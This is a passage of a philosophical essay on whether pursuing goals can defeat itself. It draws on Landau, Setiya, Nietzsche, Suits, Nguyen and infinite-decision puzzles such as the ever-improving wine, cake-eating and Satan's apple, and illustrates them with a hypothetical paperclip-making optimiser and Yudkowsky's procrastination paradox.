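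Landau illustrates the paradox by changing the myth of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to push a block of marble up a mountain for ever, only for it to roll down each time. In Landau's version, the block one day stays at the top. Sisyphus is jubilant, and he sleeps, admires the view and enjoys the thought that he has beaten the gods. Then he grows restless and misses the climb. In the end he sighs, pushes the block down the slope and walks after it to begin again. Schopenhauer could not have told the story this way, because for him the climb would have been as miserable as resting at the top.

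The evidence that people are like this is mostly literary. Landau quotes Pascal on loving the hunt more than the capture, and Oscar Wilde, who thought that getting what one wants was the worse of life's two tragedies. Landau himself claims only that success "sometimes" diminishes joy. Setiya says his project isn't empirical, and notes that researchers disagree about how often midlife unhappiness amounts to a crisis. So neither has shown that finishing things usually feels empty.

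Landau also reverses means and ends too quickly. A mountaineer may want both to climb and to stand on the summit, and would be sorry to lose either. Harry Frankfurt held that people need final ends partly to have worthwhile things to do, but this doesn't make those ends less genuine.

Landau believes that many philosophies and religions contain ways of coping with the paradox, often without their authors noticing. One can act from duty, as Kant recommended, so that the result no longer decides whether the act was worthwhile. One can practise virtue for its own sake, like the Stoics, or believe with Spinoza that one could not have acted otherwise. One can also admit, like Camus, that one's goals are arbitrary and pursue them anyway.

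The remedy most relevant to optimisers is to adopt an end that one can approach but never reach, as Landau thinks believers do when they strive towards a transcendent God. On this view, calculating the decimals of pi is an ideal goal for Bostrom's machine, at least while its energy lasts. Setiya would disagree, because he classes a project with an unreachable end point, such as listing all the prime numbers, as telic. It still aims at completion, so whoever pursues it is always at a distance from the goal. Landau accepts an endless pursuit because he sees the danger in reaching the goal, but Setiya wants an activity whose aim one already achieves while doing it.

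### Is it enough to enjoy the walk?

Kauppinen, in *Against Seizing the Day*, thinks that Setiya exaggerates the problem and offers a remedy that would not cure it. Kauppinen says that a meaningful life merits attitudes such as pride, fulfilment and admiration. He then imagines a slacker who gives up on a career to go for walks, smoke weed and hang out with people. The slacker's days are full of activities that can't be completed, but they merit very little pride, fulfilment or admiration. The slacker has achieved nothing, although achievement was never the aim.

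Setiya advises people to look for the atelic side of the projects they already have, not to live the slacker's life. Kauppinen has two objections. First, someone trying to solve a puzzle in epistemology has to care about solving it, or they are hardly doing philosophy. They can't consistently think that the solution is pointless and that working towards it is splendid. Second, if a project is pointless, so is the activity that serves it. An accountant who uses complex mathematics to cheat pensioners, and begins to doubt that his life has meaning, will get little comfort from attending to the mathematics.

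The objection about consistency doesn't apply to everything Setiya says, since he allows that telic ends can be valuable for their own sake and complains only when they dominate a life. But he is also tempted, with "much self-doubt", by the idea that in an ideal life people could treat telic activities purely as means, and the objection has real force against that idea. The accountant's case shows only that a bad project can spoil an otherwise worthwhile activity. Kauppinen has to show that every such activity needs a worthwhile project behind it, but Mill was not trying to finish anything when he read Wordsworth.

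Kauppinen is more persuasive in answering the claim that completing a goal removes it from one's life. He accepts this for some goals, such as visiting Paris just to have been there. But many completed projects go on mattering because later ones build on them. A philosophy degree can show a student problems she couldn't have recognised before and prepare her to work on them. Things she did along the way, including some that seemed a waste of time, may leave her better at whatever she tries next. Someone learning an instrument masters one technique and finds there is always more to learn.

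This also helps with Landau's paradox, although Kauppinen doesn't discuss it. Landau's Sisyphus goes back to the same rock and slope, having learned nothing he can use elsewhere. He might have felt differently if his first success had prepared him for a better task.

The reply depends on there being a next project. The clip-maker's digger leads to more clips, but clip 110 leads to nothing. A lexicographer who finishes his dictionary has skills that would be very useful for a second one, but if the first took him forty years, he may not have time to write another. Kauppinen recognises this difficulty and bases his account of the midlife crisis on it. A professor's fourth book may be a big advance in her field, but it won't change her life as her first job did. He thinks many people find around midlife that they have stopped getting anywhere new in the things that matter most to them.

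Kauppinen suggests that at that stage they need a different kind of project, such as bringing up children, governing a country or running a shelter for dogs. These projects have no point at which they are complete, so they are atelic in the linguistic sense. But unlike an aimless walk, they serve something beyond the activity, such as the welfare of the dogs, and people can do them well or badly. He calls them weakly atelic and the walk strongly atelic. Weakly atelic projects have much the same structure as the maintenance goals that designers give to software agents.

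His example is Lisa, a volunteer who has taken responsibility for the shelter. She may dislike doing the accounts and scrubbing the floor, but her commitment makes these chores part of looking after the animals, and she can be proud of them. The lexicographer might find something similar in keeping his dictionary up to date.

Setiya and Kauppinen are closer than they first appear. Several of Setiya's own examples, including the study of philosophy, are weakly atelic by Kauppinen's definition, and both want people to have some aims that success doesn't end. They still disagree about whether such an aim can be complete in the present. Kauppinen says it can't, because even an afternoon with friends owes its value to what those people have done for each other in the past and would do in future. His case against the slacker also depends on measuring meaning by what merits pride and admiration.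 He gives reasons for this measure but no full defence, and a contented slacker could reject it.

### An agent with no need of a purpose

Everyone in this dispute assumes that having a purpose is good, apart from the good of the purpose itself. This is probably true for most people. Setiya mentions in a footnote that some people may not care whether their ends are telic. They would escape the crisis, though he could still say that their lives have the defect and that they haven't noticed it. That would be a judgement about what is good for a person, and it applies only to something with a life that can go well or badly.

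The clip-maker as described so far values only clips, so losing its purpose isn't bad by its own standard. Someone might pity it for living like that, but the pity wouldn't show that it had chosen the wrong plan.

Suppose, though, that the clip-maker did need a purpose. Let N be the number of clips it makes and T the number of hours it spends working on them, and let each of those hours be worth v clips to it. Its utility is then

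U = N + vT

As before, the world ends after 1,000 hours and the machine can work at any steady pace up to one clip an hour. At full speed it turns all its metal into clips and scores 110 + 110v. If it makes one clip roughly every nine hours and five minutes, it finishes the last one just as the world ends and scores 110 + 1,000v. The two plans tie if v is zero, but the slow plan scores higher for any v above zero. No other plan can then score more, because the slow plan has both the most clips and the most hours.

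So a need for purpose gives this machine a reason to work slowly, but not to spare its body. If it could work only at full speed, stopping after the free metal would score 100 + 100v, which is worse than carrying on for any value of v. Holding back the last ten units so that it always had something left to do wouldn't help, because a goal it had decided never to finish wouldn't give it any work. Such a goal would be just the kind of pretext that Landau describes.

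The slow plan would not satisfy Setiya either. A telic project is still telic when it takes longer, so the machine would still be getting rid of its purpose, only more slowly. To meet his standard, it would have to care about something like tending clips, which it could be doing fully at any moment. The machine has no reason to adopt this different goal unless it already wants something besides clips.

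Mill did want more than reform. In 1826 he asked himself whether its success would make him happy. Someone who cared only about reform could have answered no, as he did, and gone back to work, since the reforms would have done other people just as much good. The answer was a disaster for Mill because he had relied on the struggle for reform to make his own life worth living.

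## The view that pursuit can itself be the goal, renewed by new ends

An agent that, unlike Mill, wanted the struggle from the start could take up a new end whenever it finished an old one. Completing an end would then be one more stage of the pursuit. Nietzsche seems to have thought that people are, or should be, like this.

### Wanting something to overcome

Reginster (2007), in *Nietzsche's New Happiness*, begins with the novelist Stendhal, who devoted three years to his longing to study mathematics in Paris and was bored once he got there. Schopenhauer's best explanation of boredom was that people want to have desires as well as to satisfy them. Reginster objects that a prisoner who badly wants to get out can still be bored, because he can do nothing about it. People also get bored with tasks that are too easy, and they can tire even of achievements they consider good in themselves. Reginster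 concludes that a bored person lacks a challenging activity.

Reginster thinks Nietzsche's "will to power" is a desire for the activity of overcoming resistance, not for the state of having overcome it. Many readers have taken it to be a desire to dominate. But someone who only wanted to dominate would be delighted if everybody gave in at once, whereas Nietzsche describes a will that goes looking for opponents.

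Something is a resistance only in relation to a desire it obstructs. A puzzle, for example, is a resistance only to someone who wants to solve it. The will to power therefore depends on some other desire, which makes it a second-order desire, one whose object includes another desire. Reginster gives three conditions for satisfying it.

1. The agent has a first-order desire for some definite thing.
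2. Something resists the agent's getting that thing.
3. The agent succeeds in overcoming the resistance.

Once the agent has overcome the resistance, there is none left, so satisfying the will to power brings about its dissatisfaction. Reginster calls this the paradox of the will to power. One of Nietzsche's favourite illustrations was the Greek contest. The competitors want to play, but they aren't really playing unless they try their hardest to win, and winning ends the game.

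Reginster denies that this makes the pursuit self-defeating. Anyone can satisfy the will to power by overcoming something. Satisfying it can't bring fulfilment, a state in which nothing is left to desire, but Nietzsche's "new happiness" doesn't require that. On this view, Stendhal was bored in Paris because he needed something else to do, and his boredom is no evidence that he had wanted the wrong thing.

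Winning a single contest doesn't defeat the aim in Parfit's sense, because a competitor who refuses to win has overcome nothing, but winning can defeat it over a longer period. Suppose a village has only two serious chess players. One of them can win a hard game every week for ten years, or she can play so ruthlessly that her rival gives up chess after one year. The first course gives her about 520 hard-won games and the second about 52. If she tried to overcome as much as she could as soon as she could, she would miss nine-tenths of the hard-won games she wanted. This may just be bad planning, but Reginster's conclusion still seems to need the assumption that one success doesn't use up a whole supply of challenges.

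Reginster remarks in a note that one can't coherently endorse an end and also will opposition to it, and that a player who wants to win but hopes for opponents strong enough to beat her may seem to be doing this. The contradiction disappears if she ranks whole courses of events, putting a hard win above an easy one and an easy win above a defeat. The two wins may have the same final score, so only a utility function over histories can represent this ranking.

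### Ends that people need to have

An agent like this needs a steady supply of things to want. The usual account of means and ends explains little about where they come from, since it takes final ends as given and finds usefulness only in the means. Frankfurt (2009) argues in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, first published in 1992, that final ends are useful too. People need things to care about, partly because without them they would have nothing worthwhile to do. A final end meets this need only because the person values it for its own sake, rather than merely for its usefulness.

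Frankfurt imagines someone who could do an enormous amount of good by pressing a button. He thinks a life in which pressing it was the only meaningful activity would be less meaningful than one devoted to a smaller good that took complex and varied work. On the outcome view, pressing the button is obviously better. Both judgements can be right, since Frankfurt's is about what it is like to live that life and the other is about how much good the person does. Presumably the person should press the button and then find something else to do.

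But if people need final ends, can they adopt one for that reason? An end adopted because it is useful looks like an instrumental end. Schmidtz, in *Choosing Ends*, answers that the reasons for choosing an end can differ from the reasons for pursuing it. His example is Kate, a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but wants to settle on a career. She chooses surgery, and in time comes to pursue it for its own sake. Settling on a career was what Schmidtz calls a maieutic end, one that a person achieves by coming to have other ends. (The word comes from midwifery, to which people have compared Socrates's way of teaching.)

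If Kate had gone into surgery purely for prestige, she would lose her reason to continue once she stopped caring about prestige. The end of settling on a career is different, because she achieved it when she made her choice, and her work doesn't depend on her still having that end. She may still value having a career. Schmidtz compares this to a parked car, which its owner values all day but would chase only if the brake failed.

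Kate reached her maieutic end when her work began, whereas the builder of a house reaches his goal when the work is over. Completing her kind of goal starts a pursuit, and if she one day tires of surgery, she will have that goal again. The lexicographer who has finished his dictionary is in the same position, because he must look for something to do for the first time in forty years. Schmidtz thinks maieutic ends, such as choosing a career or a spouse, all serve one overarching end of finding things to live for.

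Setiya could reply that whatever the lexicographer finds next will be one more thing to finish. He may be right, but a person who has run out of projects still has the project of finding one, which weakens the idea that finishing drains a life of purpose. The search can be painful, as Schmidtz admits of the drive to find a career or a spouse, and it may fail. He describes a chess grandmaster whose devotion to the game has withered his capacity to find anything else important, so that he will have nothing if he ever tires of chess.

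Frankfurt adds that people can't choose final ends unless they already care about some things, because they need those to ask what else to care about. Schmidtz largely agrees, but says the starting point can be more like a launching pad than a foundation. People begin with a bare instinct to survive. Survival alone can't hold their interest for long, so they look for things to live for, and once they find some, survival matters as a means to those things.

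An agent can renew its pursuit with new ends only if it already wants, in some form, to have ends. The original clip-maker cares only about clips, so it has no such desire. Even if it could give itself a new final end, it would judge each candidate by how many clips would result, and after clip 110 no candidate would result in any.

### Taking the long way on purpose

Games show most clearly how someone can adopt an end for the sake of pursuing it. The philosopher Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Broadview Press' *Philosophizing About Games* reprints his dialogue between Smith, who has never heard of games, and Jones. Both are travelling from A to C, Smith to hear a concert and Jones as part of a race. The quickest way is through B, but there is a rule against going that way, and Smith can't understand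 why Jones wants to keep it. Jones explains that he has no particular interest in being at C. He wants to get there without going through B, and to do it before Robinson does.

Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits’ Utopia of Gameplay*, quotes Suits's full definition of playing a game, which has four parts. The player tries to bring about a state of affairs, such as a ball going through a hoop. The player uses only permitted means. The rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones. And the player accepts the rules just because they make the activity possible, whereas someone who only wanted the ball to go through the hoop could use a ladder.

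Nguyen (2019), in *Games and the Art of Agency*, points out that this definition covers two different motives. In achievement play, a person wants to win, either for its own sake or for something that comes with it, such as money. In striving play, they take on an interest in winning for the sake of the struggle. Nguyen took up racquetball with his wife for health and enjoyment. If a professional offered free lessons to him alone, he might reasonably refuse, because the lessons would make their games less evenly matched. Someone who wanted to win as often as possible would accept.

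His other evidence comes from what he calls stupid games, which are fun only if people try to win, although the best part is failing. In one, the players put paper bags over their heads and stumble around trying to pull off each other's bags. The winner is the last person with a bag on, and the others try not to laugh while they wait for the winner to notice.

Striving players have what Nguyen calls disposable ends. During a board game they may worry about who has more green tokens, and an hour later they sweep the tokens into a plastic bag and no longer care. This is a problem for Landau, who believed that seeing a goal as a pretext for keeping busy robs it of importance. Players know that the goal is a pretext and care about it anyway. It is also a problem for Kauppinen's claim that one can't think a result pointless and the work towards it splendid, at least if he means it to apply to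 every activity.

Neither of them has to give up much, though. An end is disposable because we lose little by dropping it, and the lexicographer couldn't have discarded his dictionary so easily after four decades. Schmidtz's builders of model ships are perhaps closer to how most people feel about their work. They would lose interest if a ship took only a moment to assemble, but they also have to find the finished ship beautiful.

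### Why not put off winning?

If the struggle is the point, a player about to win seems to have a good reason to avoid winning. In chess without a clock, she could avoid checkmate and keep moving her pieces for as long as her opponent tolerated it. Yorke put this difficulty to Nguyen, who tells a story about a ten-year-old boy who was beating his father at Monopoly. The boy enjoyed it so much that whenever his father was about to go bankrupt, the boy gave him money so that he could bankrupt him again.

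Reginster's conditions provide part of an answer. A player who puts off checkmate forever never overcomes her opponent, so she doesn't get what she wanted. And a father who survives only on his son's gifts is hardly resisting. But the conditions don't rule out a moderate delay. A player could drag out the game for an extra hour, then win, and have both a longer struggle and a success.

Nguyen's own answer is that, to become absorbed, a player has to put her larger purpose out of her mind and treat winning as a final end until the game is over. If she kept that purpose in mind, she would have to worry about winning too soon as well as about losing, and she could never feel gripped by a desperate struggle. Nguyen describes this as a layered agency, with a temporary self that wants only to win inside a fuller self that wants the experience. He compares it to what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick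 called the paradox of hedonism, that people don't get pleasure by aiming directly at it.

With the layers, the player loses sight of her reason for a while but still has it, and Nguyen accepts that some aims need more than that. Someone who pursues love for the sake of their own pleasure doesn't love the other person, even if they forget the motive. Relaxing is an easier case, because although people can't relax by trying to, they can relax by playing something.

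Critics have doubted that players forget so completely. The philosopher Adrian Currie imagines a rich guest who offers a collection of Fabergé eggs to the winner of the paper-bag game. The players would become serious and stop having fun, which suggests that their larger purpose had been affecting how they played until then. Nguyen (2021), in *The opacity of play*, replies that he meant total absorption only as an extreme case, found mostly in settings like tournaments. He adds that a player can switch quickly between the two layers. When a beginner makes a ruinous mistake in the first few moves of a board game, an experienced player may step back from trying to win, decide not to exploit the mistake, and then return to playing as hard as possible.

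This explains why people don't usually put off winning. It also allows for them to hold back sometimes, which seems right. If the village chess player gives her rival a handicap so that he keeps coming, she can still play each game to win. But the explanation depends on facts about human attention. An agent that could keep its larger purpose in view without spoiling the pursuit would have no reason to forget it, and might well put off finishing. The clip-maker that valued its working hours did this when it slowed to one clip every ten hours.

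The other half of the objection is that such an agent would set up obstacles just to overcome them. Suits accepted this. One of his characters, a businessman named Lovegold, realises he has been keeping a weak competitor in business, at some cost to his profits, because he enjoys competing. He is surprised to find that he has been playing a game for over a year, but sees no reason to be ashamed of it.

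Suits went further and imagined a utopia in which machines meet every need. With nothing they had to do, he thought, people would despair like Alexander the Great with no more worlds to conquer, and only games could keep them going. The rules of a game create a scarcity that the world no longer supplies. He expected these games to be better than any of today's and wanted people to start designing them. Yorke objects that nobody can design them now, because they would have to satisfy people in a culture we cannot imagine, so we have no good reason to believe that such a life would be ideal. The objection counts against Suits's confidence about an entire life of games, but not against the more modest claim that invented obstacles can sometimes replace real ones when those run short.

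### Would the clip-maker melt its clips?

Suppose that a clip-maker cares how many clips it makes and not at all how many exist. It bends one clip an hour, needs another hour to melt a clip back into metal, and has 1,000 hours before the world ends. The first 100 clips come from the free metal and the last ten from its body, and every clip in between requires it to melt an old one. If it makes M clips in all, then

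M + (M − 110) = 1,000

so M is 555. The machine melts 445 clips along the way. It uses its body at the very end because bending itself saves ten hours of melting, and without that it would make only 550. When the world ends there are 110 clips and no machine, exactly as if it had wanted the clips.

The machine's preferences are consistent, and it has carried out its best plan. The plan looks ridiculous only to someone who assumes that the point of making clips is to have them. However, melting doesn't keep the machine from running out of usable metal. If each melting wasted a tenth of a unit, there would be too little free metal for another clip after the 991st, even if the world lasted forever. A machine that valued working time instead, and could slow down as before, would have no reason to melt anything.

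A clip-maker with a will to power would behave differently. It would have to want clips, because otherwise nothing could stand in its way, and it would have to find them hard to make. Reginster says that such an agent can't undo what it has done and do it again, because it has already overcome the resistance. He is surely right about solving a problem or discovering a country, but the claim is less clear for climbing a hill or beating a chess opponent, which can be just as hard the second time. Whether remaking a clip counts depends on what made it hard. If the difficulty was working out how to bend the wire, the agent overcame it with the first clip. If the metal is so unpredictable that every clip presents new difficulties, the 500th may be as good as the first.

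Melting the clips can also be seen as something more ordinary, like resetting a board game. Chess players put the pieces back after every game, and nobody thinks they are undoing their work. The boy playing Monopoly went wrong by resetting the board in the middle of the game. A clip-maker that treated making clips as a game, with a rule against melting them during a round, could want every clip it made until the round was over, then melt them all and start again.

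These machines may stop for different reasons. The original clip-maker, which counts the clips it makes, stops when it runs out of time or metal. The one with a will to power may stop while it still has metal, if it has already made every kind of clip that was hard to make. Having nothing left to overcome would matter to this machine, but not to the original clip-maker.

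## The view that maximising fails when there is no best time to finish

A chess player who drags out a won game for an extra hour still wins it, but an optimiser that can always gain by waiting longer may never finish. Each time it compares finishing now with finishing later, later is better, and if it acts on every such comparison it ends up with nothing. These are the clearest cases in which pursuing a goal defeats it, although each depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

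### A wine that never stops improving

In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock asked when one should drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves for ever. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* reprints the puzzle. Suppose the owner will live for ever, is in no hurry, and gets t units of enjoyment from drinking the wine after t years. Whatever date the owner picks, a year later would have been better. But an owner who never opens the bottle gets nothing, which is worse than drinking it after a single year.

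A maximiser cannot choose the best plan here, because no plan ranks highest. Waiting for ever is also a plan, and it ties with drinking immediately for last place. The owner ends up with it by following a different rule, "wait whenever waiting is better", which is the obvious substitute for choosing the best plan. That rule leads to the best date when there is one, but here there is none, so the owner never drinks.

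How much this matters depends on how the wine improves. Suppose its quality climbs towards 100 points without ever reaching it, and is at 99 points after 99 years. An owner who drinks it then would have gained less than one more point, however long they waited. If the quality instead rises without limit, an owner who drinks the wine at any time could have had more than twice as many points by waiting long enough.

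Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, make the same distinction using an offer from God to live for any finite time one likes. Someone for whom extra years matter less and less, up to some limit, can ask for a very large number. The three think even this advice would be arbitrary for someone who values every extra year equally. Such a person can only rank the choices, with two years better than one, and so on. To explain how anyone would settle on a number, they say that Buridan's ass, standing between two equally attractive bales of hay, also goes to one of them rather than die of indecision. The comparison is imperfect, because the ass has nothing to regret, whereas someone who asks for a million years can see that a million and one was better.

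Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, is more willing to give advice. If no option is best but their value has an upper limit, he allows any choice that comes extremely close to that limit. If there is no limit, he allows any choice above some very high threshold. He adopts this rule partly for convenience. It gets the owner to drink the wine, but the owner's preferences don't determine where the threshold should be.

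### One cake and endless days

Economists know a similar difficulty as the cake-eating problem, in which the cake stands for a stock that doesn't grow back, such as groundwater in some places. Someone has one cake and an endless series of days on which to eat it. Eating an amount c in a day gives √c units of enjoyment, so a second slice on the same day adds less than the first. The eater adds up the enjoyment of all the days and gives every day the same weight. (The cake is only for pleasure, unlike in the economist Tjalling Koopmans's version, where the eater needs a minimum ration to survive.)

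If the eater spreads the cake evenly over N days, the total is

N × √(1/N) = √N

Eating it all in one day scores 1, spreading it over four days scores 2, and spreading it over 10,000 days scores 100. Adding days always raises the score, and the daily slice shrinks towards nothing. In the limit, the daily slice is zero and so is the total.

A crumb adds more enjoyment on a day with less cake, so if a plan gives different amounts to any two days, evening them out improves it. The best plan would therefore have to give every day the same amount. But one cake can't provide the same amount on infinitely many days unless that amount is zero, and eating nothing is the worst plan.

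Even a plan with an infinite total can be improved. Suppose the eater has half the cake on the first day, a third of what remains on the second, a quarter of what remains on the third, and so on, so that the total grows without limit. The first two slices are a half and a sixth of the cake. If the eater instead takes a third of the cake on each of those days and changes nothing else, the running total is about 0.04 higher from the second day onwards. One could refuse to compare infinite totals and call all such plans equally good, but this would ignore a gain on the second day that nothing later takes away.

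Mitra and Sorger (2015), in *Noncooperative Resource Exploitation by Patient Players*, credit David Gale's work of 1967 with the result that a lone eater who doesn't discount has no best plan. Discounting, which means giving later results less weight at a fixed rate, restores one. Suppose each day counts for 0.9 times as much as the day before. At the best plan, moving a crumb from one day to the next can't help, so the enjoyment it would add today must equal 0.9 times what it would add tomorrow. With square-root enjoyment, this gives

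1/√c(t) = 0.9/√c(t + 1), so c(t + 1) = 0.81 × c(t)

Each slice is 81% of the last, so the eater must take 19% of what remains every day for the slices to add up to one cake. The discounted total is about 2.29, compared with 1 for eating the whole cake at once.

This plan has no finishing date either. About 12% of the cake is left after ten days, and some will always remain. An optimiser can therefore have a best plan without having a best time to finish. The undiscounted cake is a problem only because it has no best plan.

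The problem also disappears if enjoyment is linear, so that half a cake gives exactly half as much as a whole one. Every schedule for eating the whole cake then scores 1, so the eater loses nothing by finishing it today. The original clip-maker avoids the problem for the same reason, because its final count is the same at any speed. Even a clip-maker that valued the square root of each hour's output would have a best plan, which is to make one clip an hour for 110 hours. Clips come whole, so it could not spread them any further.

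### When other people are eating too

Competition can also restore a solution, which is the surprising part of Mitra and Sorger's paper. In their model, several players eat from the same cake, and each cares only about their own share. They look for an equilibrium in which each player takes a fixed fraction of what is left, and no player could do better by eating differently while the others carry on. When nobody discounts, such an equilibrium exists only if extra consumption doesn't lose its value too quickly. The elasticity that measures this loss must be less than (m − 1)/m for m players. For square-root enjoyment, it is 1/2.

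Two players with square-root enjoyment just miss the condition, since (2 − 1)/2 is exactly 1/2. Three players meet it, and each takes a quarter of the remaining cake every day. The other two therefore eat half of any cake a player saves. This discourages saving much as discounting does, although nobody cares less about the future. The effect is strong enough that three such players still have an equilibrium if each day counts for up to about 6% more than the day before.

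Although the solution gives each player a best plan, it is not a good outcome for them. Each gets slices of a quarter, a sixteenth, a sixty-fourth and so on, with a total enjoyment of exactly 1. If they agreed to share the cake equally over four days, each would get about 1.15. A player left alone with a third of the cake would again have no best plan, but many of the available plans would give more enjoyment than competition did.

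### Building capacity for ever

Suppose the clip-maker has unlimited metal, and in each period it can either make clips or double its capacity, which starts at one clip a period. If the world lasts ten periods and the machine invests for the first k of them, it makes

(10 − k) × 2ᵏ

clips. Investing for seven periods yields 384. Investing for eight leaves two periods at 256 clips each, and investing for nine leaves one period at 512, so either way it makes 512 clips, the most it can. As with the digger, the best plan starts with a long stretch without clips.

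By the same argument, the machine never has a reason to stop investing if there is no last period. If it delays production by one period, it loses one period's output at its present capacity and gains that amount in every later period. It makes up the loss after one period of production and is ahead after two. Every plan that starts production therefore eventually produces less than the plan that starts one period later, and a machine that always invests makes no clips.

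Discounting may not give the machine a reason to stop. Each further doubling multiplies the value of its plan by twice the discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, which solved the cake problem, each further investment still makes the plan 1.8 times as good. The machine would have a reason to stop only if it gave each period less than half the weight of the one before.

Arntzenius and colleagues tell a version of this story in which a man arrives in Purgatory. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. A day in Heaven is as pleasant as a day in Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. Every evening, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell. Since each deal is good on its own, he accepts them all and spends eternity in Hell.

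Arntzenius and colleagues think that his mistake is to ignore which offers he will accept later. Two days in Heaven are worth having only if he will eventually collect them. Similarly, doubling capacity is worth something only if the machine will one day use it. A machine that expects to invest for ever should make clips now, because the extra capacity would go to waste, while one that expects to start production next period and keep producing should invest now. A machine that reconsiders every period can't rely on either forecast, because acting on it each time would make it false.

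This also weakens a claim about a simpler case in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), in which an agent can either tap an entire reservoir or maintain it for another step. According to the paper, an agent that in effect believed in an infinite horizon would never tap the reservoir and would keep giving up utility to maintain it. That is right for an agent that compares tapping now only with tapping one step later. But an agent that foresaw that it would wait forever would have a good reason to tap at once.

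### Satan's apple

Foresight is not always enough. In a puzzle by Arntzenius and colleagues, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She may eat as many as she likes, but if she eats infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden. In Meacham's version, the first piece is worth 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and expulsion is worth −10. The first n pieces together are worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ. All of them together are worth 1, so eating them all leaves Eve with 1 − 10 = −9.

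Satan advises Eve to think about one piece at a time. If she is going to take only finitely many of the others, taking the first piece gives her more apple and no penalty. If she is going to take infinitely many of the others, she will be expelled anyway, and taking the first piece still gives her more apple. Taking it is better in both cases. The same is true of every other piece, so she takes them all. Unlike the man in Purgatory, Eve has considered what she will do later, and taking each piece is better whatever that turns out to be.

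Arntzenius and colleagues find a mistake in the argument that Eve should take every piece if she has to choose them all at once. Suppose someone is dressing for a party from a finite wardrobe, and a certain pair of green trousers improves every outfit. The best outfit must include them, because any other could be improved by changing the trousers. This reasoning works because a finite wardrobe guarantees that there is a best outfit. Eve has no best selection, since she could improve any finite one by adding a piece. So although taking each piece improves almost any selection, it doesn't follow that she should take every piece. She should take some large finite number, and as with the wine, no number is the right one.

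The step-by-step version is harder. Satan offers the first piece after a minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so he has offered every piece within two minutes. Arntzenius and colleagues say that what Eve should do depends on whether she can bind herself, meaning fix her later choices in advance so that she can't reconsider them. If she can, she may commit herself to taking the first million pieces and no others.

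An ordinary resolution to stop after a million pieces won't help Eve, because she would still be free to take one more, and taking it would still be better. If she is sure that her present choice doesn't affect later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she is rationally required to take every piece, even though she knows how this will end. They make the conclusion easier to accept by replacing Eve with an endless row of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so recommending piece 37 is the best that adviser can do for Eve.

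Binding would also have to be extraordinarily reliable. Suppose Eve has committed herself to stopping, but has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece anyway. As the philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out, over infinitely many pieces she is then certain to take infinitely many, so the commitment is worthless.

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that agents like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". On this view standard decision theory is sound, and such agents do badly because of their situation. The same defence would apply to a clip-maker that invests for ever because it can't commit itself to stopping after, say, fifty doublings.

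Meacham rejects the defence, which he generalises into the principle that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He objects that giving Eve the power to bind herself changes the case by giving her extra options, and that a theory's good advice to someone with those options doesn't excuse its advice to someone without them. Omniscience would be useful too, but nobody thinks a theory may give terrible advice to everyone who lacks it.

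The defence would be stronger if no theory worked for Eve, since a theory can't be at fault for not doing the impossible. Meacham therefore constructs one that does. Under his "cohesive" decision theory, agents should follow the strategy they would have chosen to bind themselves to at the start, given their initial beliefs and values. That strategy can take account of what they learn later. An agent who follows this theory can take the first hundred pieces and refuse the rest without any special power of commitment.

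One might ask why Eve should care about a strategy she would have chosen earlier, when one more piece would clearly improve her position now. Meacham replies that this question assumes the standard theory, which he disputes. His reply is fair, and the principle he attacks does seem too generous. His own theory removes the pressure to go on for ever, but it doesn't give Eve a best stopping point either. It permits her to stop once she has enough, where "enough" is set by the same arbitrary threshold as before.

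### What a certain loss proves

Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, place the apple in a wider class of cases with what they call a discontinuity at infinity. Every choice in an infinite sequence accords with plausible principles, but the sequence leads to a limit that is much worse than the values along the way would suggest. Eve's score climbs towards 1 but drops to −9 at the limit. In the cake case, the score likewise rises with every extra day but is zero at the limit.

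This matters for coherence because philosophers often use money-pump arguments to defend the claim that preferences should be consistent. Suppose someone has A, but prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. They will pay a little to swap A for B, B for C, and C for A, and will then be willing to repeat the cycle. The certain loss is supposed to show that something is wrong with their preferences.

Eve is vulnerable in a similar way. Suppose Satan charges her a tenth of the value of each piece. Each purchase is worth making, but if she makes them all, she pays a tenth of a unit in total and loses her place in Eden. She would then pay several units to cancel everything and start again, and Satan could repeat the process. Yet her preferences are not circular. Her first priority is to stay in Eden, and her second is to have more apple.

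Bartha and colleagues examine several proposed solutions, including binding and models in which an agent revises its forecast of its own choices while it deliberates. They conclude that if these solutions fail, money-pump arguments are invalid, because the examples show that even an agent with faultless preferences can make choices that guarantee a loss. Arntzenius and colleagues similarly say that Dutch books, which are sets of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss, prove nothing when there are infinitely many bets.

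An optimiser that invests for ever may therefore have consistent preferences. It still fails to produce the clips, but that failure doesn't show that its goal was incoherent.

### Leaving it to the next agent

Agent foundations has its own version of endless delay. Yudkowsky's 2013 note *The Procrastination Paradox* describes an AI that can replace itself with an improved successor, which can do the same in turn. The AI's only goal is that somebody presses a certain button at some time, and pressing it today is as good as pressing it in a thousand years. At every step, the current agent can press the button or leave it to its successor, and it is willing to leave it if it can prove that the button will still get pressed.

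The agent reasons that its successor has the same goal and will leave the button alone only if it has proved that a later agent will press it. Because the agent trusts its successor's proofs, it concludes that either the successor or a later agent will press the button, so there is no need to press it now. Every successor reasons the same way, so no agent ever presses the button, even though each believes that a later one will.

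The cause differs from that in Pollock's puzzle. The wine is always better next year, but the button is no better pressed later, and pressing it today would have been a best plan. The fault is in the proof, because each agent relies on the next to achieve the goal and there is no last agent to achieve it.

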